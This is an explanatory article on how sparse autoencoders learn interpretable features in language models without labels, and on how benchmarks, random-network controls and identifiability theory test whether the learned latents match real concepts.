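# Learning interpretable features in sparse autoencoders without labels

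## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and where can labels enter?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to make the inside of a larger one readable. The larger network, often a language model, turns each piece of its input into long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. The SAE learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called its dictionary. If the method works, each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as legal language or words that begin with "w". Nobody labels which passages contain legal language, and the SAE is trained only to rebuild the lists accurately from few directions. Researchers don't yet know how well this training alone separates one concept from another, or what labels would add.

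### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Attention modules in the layers mix information between tokens (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so a token's activation also reflects the text around it.

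In some layers, each number in an activation is the output of a single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so an activation is hard to interpret one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

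One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature, in this literature, is a property that the network itself represents. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can give each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions, but then a feature that is present makes its neighbours appear slightly present too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this interference and argue that it does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together.

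They tested the idea on tiny networks trained to compress a known set of features through a narrow layer and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, and features that were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. In a run with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs with exactly opposite directions.

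If real models do the same, a neuron looks muddled because the right units are directions that span many neurons. This was the original motivation for SAEs. But the step from toy models to real ones is an inference, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) now describe the evidence for superposition as ample.

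Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it responds to two of them in the same way, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen. Neurons may also be less polysemantic than people thought in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents.

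### From photographs to language models

The method came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field treated a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns and let an algorithm learn the patterns. The algorithm minimised the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that rose when the reconstruction used many patterns. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten pictures of the American northwest. Without any labelled edges, the algorithm learned mostly short, oriented, edge-like strokes, much like the stimuli to which simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. In a more direct test, on artificial images built from known components, it recovered the components, even when they overlapped.

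A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, worked out the case that matters for superposition, in which the dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions. Such a dictionary can compose the same input in many ways, and the requirement that few elements be active selects one of them.

Olshausen also helped apply sparse coding to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it on BERT, an early transformer, and found an element that responded to the word "left" only where it meant "departed". They also found an unexpected element that responded to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

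In 2022, Elhage and colleagues named dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition, and other researchers soon published interim reports on SAEs as a way to do it that needs little compute. Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models with activations of 512 and 1,024 numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

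Bricken and colleagues first tried stronger dictionary-learning algorithms. They preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model cannot use. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is computationally intractable, so the model is surely not doing it as it runs. This is less of a concern with an SAE, which has about the same machinery as one of the model's layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, training a dictionary of 16 million directions.

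### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every unit in the dictionary. These units are the latents, and each has a direction of its own. (Many papers call them "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE learned and what the network represents.) The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

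z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of strengths and x̂ the rebuilt activation. E and D are tables of learned numbers, the columns of D being the latents' directions, while b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

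A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a text made of three exam questions. The first asks which allele is dominant in a cross of pea plants, the second which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War, and the third how a mutation alters a protein. Suppose that the activations have just two numbers and that the SAE has four latents, with these directions:

- genetics: (1, 0)
- history: (−1, 0)
- words that start with "a": (0, 1)
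- punctuation: (0, −1)

The names are for the reader's convenience, since the SAE has only the numbers. In this example, the encoder uses the same four directions, with b = 0 and c = −0.1 for every latent.

The token "allele" in the first question has the activation (1.5, 0.4). The encoder multiplies it by each direction, which gives 1.5, −1.5, 0.4 and −0.4, then subtracts 0.1 from each and sets any negative results to 0. The resulting strengths are 1.4, 0, 0.3 and 0, so genetics is strongly active, "starts with a" is weakly active, and the other two are inactive. The decoder rebuilds the activation as (1.4, 0.3).

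So four latents can share two dimensions, but only if opposed latents are not active at the same time. Punctuation never starts with "a", so the latents for those two features never conflict. But if a word about the history of genetics carried both subjects in equal measure, they would cancel to zero and neither latent would fire. In real networks, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, this interference is weaker.

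The rebuilt activation also falls short by 0.1 in each number because of how the SAE is trained. With λ at 0.2, the strengths above give a reconstruction error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.34, for a total loss of 0.36. A perfect reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 0.38, so minimizing the loss makes the strengths slightly too low.

### Fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with an older method, TopK. The encoder computes all the strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, so the loss is reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Researchers can also set L0, the average number of latents active per input, directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. With k = 2 and no offset, "allele" is reconstructed exactly as (1.5,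 0.4). With k = 1, only genetics is kept, and the error is 0.16.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however much information the token carries. To let this number vary, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch, so that for n tokens the SAE keeps the n × k largest strengths. For example, if k is 1 and a batch contains "allele" and "the", where "the" has the activation (0.1, 0.05), TopK has to use one latent for each word. BatchTopK uses both for "allele" and none for "the", which reduces the total error from about 0.16 to about 0.01. In the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in it.

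BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested, but the experiments did not directly measure whether people could interpret the latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

Neither rule depends on where a token came from. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical assumptions implicit in each rule, and under both, the strengths for different tokens are drawn independently. The SAE receives "allele" and "treaty" as two vectors, with no information about where one question ends and the next begins.

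### Events and classes

The three questions can be grouped in two ways: each question on its own, or the two genetics questions together and the history question apart. A latent that fires throughout the pea-plant question and nowhere else marks an event, which is tied to one stretch of input. If a latent fires on both genetics questions but not on the history question, it marks a class, a category that recurs across separate inputs. The history question is placed in the middle to distinguish a class latent from one that simply stays on from one token to the next. The latter can cover a whole question, but it cannot stay on from the first question to the third without also firing on the second.

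Most people who want interpretable latents want latents that represent classes. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. An event latent doesn't meet this definition, even if it is easy to describe, because it isn't reusable.

An SAE can learn event latents even though it processes tokens one at a time. Because attention mixes in the surrounding text, the activations of all the tokens in the pea-plant question may share a component specific to that question. A latent that points along this component lowers the reconstruction error on all of them. A genetics latent does too, and the loss has no term that explicitly favors either kind.

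Three questions are too few to determine what a latent marks. A latent that fires only on the first question might turn out, on a larger sample, to fire on every text about plant breeding, in which case it marks a narrow class. The distinction concerns what a latent does across many inputs, so a single passage is not enough to establish it.

### Four places for labels

Labels can enter when researchers train the dictionary, choose which latents to use, name the latents, or score them. "Unsupervised" normally describes only the training.

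To use labels in training, a researcher could tag the first and third questions "genetics" and add a term to the loss that rewards one latent for firing on exactly those two. Weak supervision would provide less information, such as that the two questions belong together, but not what they share. A label-free signal, such as the similarity between neighbouring tokens, comes from the data and needs no outside information. Standard SAEs use none of these three signals, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this training favours no particular task.

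In the same study, Cunningham and colleagues relied on outside knowledge as soon as they used the dictionary to find the latents behind one behaviour. They took prompts ending in text such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer was a name given earlier, and made a variant of each by replacing "Bob" with "Vanessa". They then ranked latents by how far copying their strengths from the variant into the original pushed the model towards the variant's answer, averaged over 50 examples. None of the latents had a label, but the ranking depended on the researchers knowing what they had changed.

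Names also come from outside the autoencoder. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which is to collect the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and summarise what they share. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the summaries, and got descriptions such as "legal terms and court case references". A latent that fires on the two genetics questions could equally well be named "genetics", "biology" or "science exam". All of these names fit the three-question text, and the choice reflects the namer's categories.

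Scoring usually needs labels too, because there is no list of the features a network really has. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets and looked for the single latent that best predicted the label in each. Their scores improved during training "despite there being no supervised training signal". Yun and colleagues checked their element for "left" against a corpus in which people had marked every word's part of speech. Using only the element's strength, they could distinguish the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained specifically for the task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5% against 96.3%. This is good evidence that training without labels can find a class. But people had chosen the element, decided that it meant "departed", and tested it on annotated text, so human judgement entered at every step after training.

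Labels introduced after training are of limited help. Suppose that a dictionary has one latent for the pea-plant question and another for the protein question, but none that covers both. A researcher with labels can select the pair, call it "genetics" and get a perfect score on the three-question text. But both latents may fail to activate on a fourth question about blood groups.

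## How can we tell whether learned features match real concepts?

Researchers have no list of a network's real features to check a dictionary against, so they rely on indirect tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight of these tests and runs them on more than 200 SAEs. Some need no labels, while others need someone to first choose a concept and gather examples of it. The two kinds sometimes favour different SAEs.

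### How well the SAE rebuilds activations

The simplest tests measure how close the rebuilt activations come to the originals. The usual score is explained variance:

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from x̄, and the squared reconstruction error averages 2, explained variance is 0.8. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts the next token when it runs on the reconstructed activations. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 if they are as bad as with activations of all zeros.

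Reconstruction and sparsity scores don't use labels or depend on how the latents divide up the information. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, by keeping a separate latent for every activation in the data. Each latent would then represent one token in one passage rather than a class of tokens.

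Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested explained variance on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and L0. When every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE had an explained variance of about 0.67, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among its latents. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is closer to real text, all four types had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

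This is a hard test because 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions, and real SAEs may recover more. But recovery rates varied widely at the same explained variance, so researchers can't tell from that score whether recovery is high or low.

### Describing a latent and predicting where it fires

Automated interpretability scoring tests one latent at a time. First, a language model describes the latent from passages that activate it, as in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Then a language model receives the description and a shuffled set of other passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

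In SAEBench, the set contains 14 passages: two on which the latent fires most strongly, two more on which it fires, and ten random ones. If the latent did not fire on any of the random passages, a judge that always predicted "no" would be right about 71% of the time, and a score of 0.8 would be only about nine percentage points better.

Interpreting features with language models is cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Language models also seem to judge much as people do. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time. Nobody has to label data in advance, though the descriptions still reflect human categories.

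A latent that is easy to describe can still be a poor one, partly because descriptions tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the data contain "Tom" only in that context, the description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because the test passages come from the same data. In an informal check of some of the latents in that study, about half the descriptions were near-perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

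The same weakness can hide whether a latent responds to one particular text or to a whole class of texts. Suppose a latent fires only on the pea-plant question but is described as "genetics". Few random passages concern genetics, so the judge will correctly predict no firing on nearly all of them, and it will correctly predict firing on other excerpts from the same question. Only a genetics passage from elsewhere would show that the description is too broad, and the test set may not contain one.

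Two different latents could get the same description and equally good scores, and scoring them one by one can't reveal the overlap. Shared descriptions seem to be common. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined the largest public collection of expert descriptions and found that 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other.

The way test items are constructed may also reveal the correct answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a rule that uses only this construction and ignores the description. On stored test results for 500 latents, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence for a description, though this doesn't prove that published rankings of latents are wrong.

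Finally, a readable latent may have little influence on what the model does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with how well their latents could steer the models' output. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they kept only the latents with the largest effect on next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

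### Random networks and random directions

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test should separate its latents from those of a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. To score each latent's description, they showed a judge model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

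They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token entered the trained model as fresh random noise, so repeated tokens no longer produced similar activations. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they still give a word such as "allele" a similar activation wherever it occurs. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and "fires on the word 'allele'" is an easy description to check.

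Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, and the results support this explanation. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while in random models most activity stayed on one or a few tokens. The SAEs had learned different kinds of latent, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference.

Other researchers replied similarly. One noted in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* that the latents sampled from a random model in the paper's appendix were all single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and found many single-token latents, as well as others that they could not sensibly interpret.

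When Karvonen and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, SAEs from the trained model did much better on two tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random model scored higher on a third labelled test, though they warn that this comparison is misleading because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. These results are a good defence of SAEs, but not of the interpretability score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports the same problem in GPT-2, where latents from a random version got high interpretability scores even though they did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start.

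Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, so that chance largely decided which inputs would activate each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

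The soft-frozen SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The small gap is not very surprising, because soft-frozen latents can still learn a good deal. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. The stricter versions did worse, with an explained variance of about 0.6, compared with 0.85 for a normal SAE. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

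### Looking for a named concept

Sparse probing starts with a concept and looks for latents that track it. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the SAE and averages each latent's activation over each text. The latent whose average differs most between the two groups becomes the input to a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the groups apart. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, such as identifying a document's language or a person's profession from their biography. It also allows probes with two or five latents, but the dictionary is easiest to interpret when a single latent is enough.

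Event latents score poorly on this test. For example, a latent that fires on one question about pea plants will do barely better than chance at detecting genetics across hundreds of separate texts.

Here, the labels are used both to select the latent and to score it. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as a normal SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also found only small differences between types of SAE, although all their SAEs clearly beat a single number from the raw activation, which scored 0.65.

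A latent that predicts a concept accurately may also track something else. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a latent for gender may look like a latent for nursing. To separate the two, a test has to vary gender while keeping occupation the same, or the reverse.

### Changing one attribute at a time

RAVEL tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one attribute of an entity in a language model's output without changing others. It uses facts that the model already outputs correctly, such as that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies the strengths of some latents from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the result back into an activation, and the language model continues from there. If the target attribute is the country, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in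 Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

RAVEL relies heavily on labels. The researcher needs a table of cities or Nobel laureates with their attributes, and a procedure trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. This training may raise the scores of weak dictionaries. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a normal BatchTopK SAE scored about 0.73, an SAE with fixed random directions scored about 0.6, and soft-frozen SAEs scored up to 0.78.

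Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that work by deleting latents. For spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so that it learns to use gender. They then set the latents most relevant to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

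S = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. The second test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents for one class at a time, such as "dentist". An SAE does well if deleting the dentist latents makes the dentist classifier much worse but hardly changes the classifiers for other professions.

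These tests ranked SAEs differently from the label-free ones. SAEBench compares seven types of SAE, most with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, it reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK at the same sparsity. But at the usual L0 of 40 to 200, it did best on sparse probing, RAVEL, both deletion tests and a measure of absorption, the failure in which narrower latents take over some of the cases a broad latent should cover.

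As dictionaries grew, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every type of SAE, but most types got worse at removing spurious correlations. Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at this as they grew. A researcher who looked only at the label-free scores would have chosen a large ordinary dictionary, which did worse on labelled tests of separating concepts.

Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other SAEs above an L0 of 200. Their advantage in removing spurious correlations also didn't appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work well.

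### A dictionary built from known concepts

A score of 0.7 is hard to judge without knowing what a well-made dictionary would get. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) build a dictionary with labels and test SAEs against it.

One study used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe every such sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The direction for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Any activation can then be approximated as the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute.

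One experiment edited a model's activations to change its answer from John to Mary. With a labelled dictionary, the edit subtracted John's direction and added Mary's. With an SAE, the edit removed one latent and added another, which gave the SAE the same freedom as the labelled dictionary. An edit counted as correct if the model then made the same prediction as it did with the activation from a sentence that contained the other name.

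They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Accuracy alone can mislead, because an SAE might have a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 latents. Swapping one of these latents for another would always give the right answer, but it would replace the whole activation. This SAE would also reconstruct activations almost perfectly with a single active latent, without separating any of the three attributes.

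Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the labelled dictionary. TopK SAEs and, to a lesser extent, the newer gated SAEs came close to it, especially when the researchers could pick the best latents for each edit. This is some of the better evidence that training without labels can separate concepts, but these SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one form, in which little besides the concepts varies. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task.

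Makelov and colleagues also tried an SAE with fixed random directions, and it did significantly worse than a normal SAE. So a demanding enough test can distinguish the two, even though several of the usual tests barely do.

The test depends on the choice of attributes. Makelov and colleagues, who call this choice crucial, took their attributes from earlier research into how GPT-2 solves this task, but no such research exists for most tasks. An SAE that divided the same information in another sensible way could also score lower, although the researchers tried to allow for this by not requiring its latents to match their attributes one to one.

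### Concepts that occur together

In real text, concepts are rarely independent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues controlled how strongly concepts were linked. They used grammar rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). By repeating some sentences, they could set how often, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

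Most latents correlated with the label of only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy stopped improving. Correlations between concepts did less harm than one might expect. One SAE design kept its score steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and another, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept its score steady even when two concepts always occurred together.

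By these measures, the latents were well separated. The researchers then tested whether they could also steer the latents separately. For each concept, they took the latent most correlated with it, set that latent to five times its highest strength in the training data, and measured the change in every concept at the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the sum of the changes in the other concepts.

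Average selectivity was 0.25 to 0.31 for standard SAEs and 0.45 to 0.84 for TopK SAEs. At 0.25, the target concept changes a quarter as much as all the other concepts combined. It may still change more than any single one of them, but the side effects are large. More correlation in the training data didn't consistently reduce selectivity. For TopK SAEs, selectivity fell in Pythia but rose in Gemma as correlation increased. A few concepts had much higher selectivity than average, so selective control is sometimes possible.

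Mueller and colleagues tested whether latents interfere with one another by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1, so each latent seems to affect several concepts without interacting with the other.

The experiment steered latents to five times their normal maximum, which may cause side effects that gentler steering would not. Earlier work suggests that the latents that best detect a concept are often not the ones that best control it. Even so, the experiment shows that a latent can track a single concept closely and still not be disentangled, because changing it also affects other concepts.

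### Changing the input instead

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues change a picture and look at the effect on the latents, rather than changing an activation and looking at the effect on the model, as the tests above do. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their concepts came from a collection of bird photographs labelled with traits such as belly pattern, and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

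The first step is to find, for each concept, the latent whose firing pattern best matches the labels. The method can then add up to two more latents that cover examples the first one missed, and it treats the concept as present if any of them fires. This allows for concepts that an SAE has split across several latents, but the method needs labels to choose which latents to combine. Combining latents gave better matches than using one.

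A latent may match an attribute only because it responds to something else that often appears with that attribute, such as a certain bird's usual background. The second step therefore uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The researchers had an image-editing model make changes such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene, and they checked the results by hand. The score, called TAPAScore, is the change in how often the latents for the added attribute fire, minus the change for the latents of the removed attribute. Suppose that after the edit the "spotted" latents fire on 60% of images instead of 10%, and the "plain" latents on 40% instead of 70%. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

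TAPAScore fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching scores also dropped clearly. Three existing measures were less reliable, and one gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. These results don't show that TAPAScore would also detect Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained SAEs, which are harder to spot than untrained ones.

Matching scores again made larger dictionaries look better than they were. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Most SAE types showed a milder version of this pattern on COCO. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall than the other types, so their advantage in SAEBench may not carry over to every kind of data.

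### The limits of labelled tests

To show that an SAE trained without labels has found the class "genetics", a researcher needs texts already sorted into genetics and other subjects. A genetics latent may be just as good without them, but nobody can confidently tell it from a latent for a few particular passages. The label-free scores can't reliably separate the two, since a latent for a few passages can also score well.

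Labelled tests cover only the concepts that someone thought to label. With one latent per task, the 35 sparse-probing tasks in SAEBench test at most 35 latents in a dictionary of about 65,000. The others may be classes that nobody has listed, events, or noise. For example, a benchmark would have covered Yun and colleagues' element for unit conversions only by luck. Results are therefore hardest to test when someone is looking for unknown concepts, which is also when training without labels is most useful.

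Artificial data avoid part of the problem because the researcher chose, and so knows, every feature in them, but real networks may organise their features differently. Another option is to train several SAEs from different random starts and keep the latents that appear each time, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests. This needs no labels and helps rule out latents that arise by chance in a single training run. However, a latent that responds to one exam question rather than a general concept could still reappear in every run that uses the same text.

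## Can sparsity alone determine the right features?

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well with different latents, so reconstruction alone can't always determine which latents to prefer. Features are identifiable if the data and a stated set of assumptions allow only one set of features, ignoring differences in order and scale. Renumbering the latents, or doubling a latent's strength while halving the length of its direction, doesn't change what the latents represent. Whether sparsity is a strong enough assumption to make features identifiable depends largely on how often they occur without one another.

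### Two features in a plane

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that two features produce them: genetics, with the direction (1, 0), and exam style, with the direction (0, 1). A token with genetics at strength 3 and exam style at strength 1 has the activation (3, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) rebuilds it just as exactly, as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). If strengths may be negative, any two directions that don't lie on one line will do. In general, if the columns of A are the true directions and z holds the strengths, then for any invertible matrix M:

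x = Az = (AM⁻¹)(Mz)

The remixed dictionary AM⁻¹, with the remixed strengths Mz, gives exactly the same activations.

Sparsity favors the true dictionary if the features often occur separately. A token in a genetics textbook might have the activation (3, 0). The true dictionary needs one latent to represent it, while the other needs two, since (3, 0) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1). The same is true of a token in a history exam question with the activation (0, 2). The more such tokens there are, the fewer latents the true dictionary needs per token on average.

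If the two features always occur together but in varying proportions, both dictionaries need two latents for every activation, so counting latents can't distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur. If their ratio is fixed, sparsity favours incorrectly merging them, because one latent can then reconstruct every activation.

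The L1 penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose that the ratio of genetics to exam style varies between 2:1 and 1:2. Reconstructing the activation (3, 3) takes strengths that add up to 6 with the true directions, but only about 4.5 with unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The penalty is about 25% lower for every activation in this range, so training would favour these two mixtures over the true features.

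By the same arithmetic, sparsity can favour latents for events over latents for classes. In the three-question text from earlier, suppose that each token's activation is the sum of a direction for its subject and a direction specific to its question. The direction specific to the pea-plant question never occurs without the one for genetics, so one latent can cover both. Three such latents, one per question, can reconstruct every activation with one active latent per token. Separate latents for the two subjects and three questions would require five latents, with two active per token, so the sparsest dictionary here consists entirely of event latents. An SAE with far fewer latents than passages can't give every passage its own latent, but it could still do so for some.

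### What the impossibility result assumes

The best-known negative result comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They consider data produced by two or more hidden factors, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture. Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a joint density:

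p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

It then shows that infinitely many transformations of the factors make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

Two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance give a simple example. Their scatter plot is a round cloud, and rotating it by 45 degrees leaves the cloud unchanged, although each new axis mixes both factors. For any process that turns the original factors into pictures, another turns the rotated factors into the same pictures, so a method that has access only to the pictures can't determine which factors are the true ones.

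The theorem allows any process for turning factors into data, whereas an SAE assumes a linear one. It also requires the factors to have a density. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Locatello and colleagues say that learning without labels may still work in practice if the data have some structure and the method makes assumptions that match it. For SAEs, the result means that sparsity has to help pick out the right features, which the theorem doesn't show to be impossible.

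They also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The models were variational autoencoders, which have few latents and no sparsity requirement. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to work out which assumptions are enough to identify the concepts. A transformation of the concepts can go undetected only if the transformed concepts still satisfy the assumptions about concepts and the resulting mixing process still satisfies the assumptions about mixing. If only reordering and rescaling meet both conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

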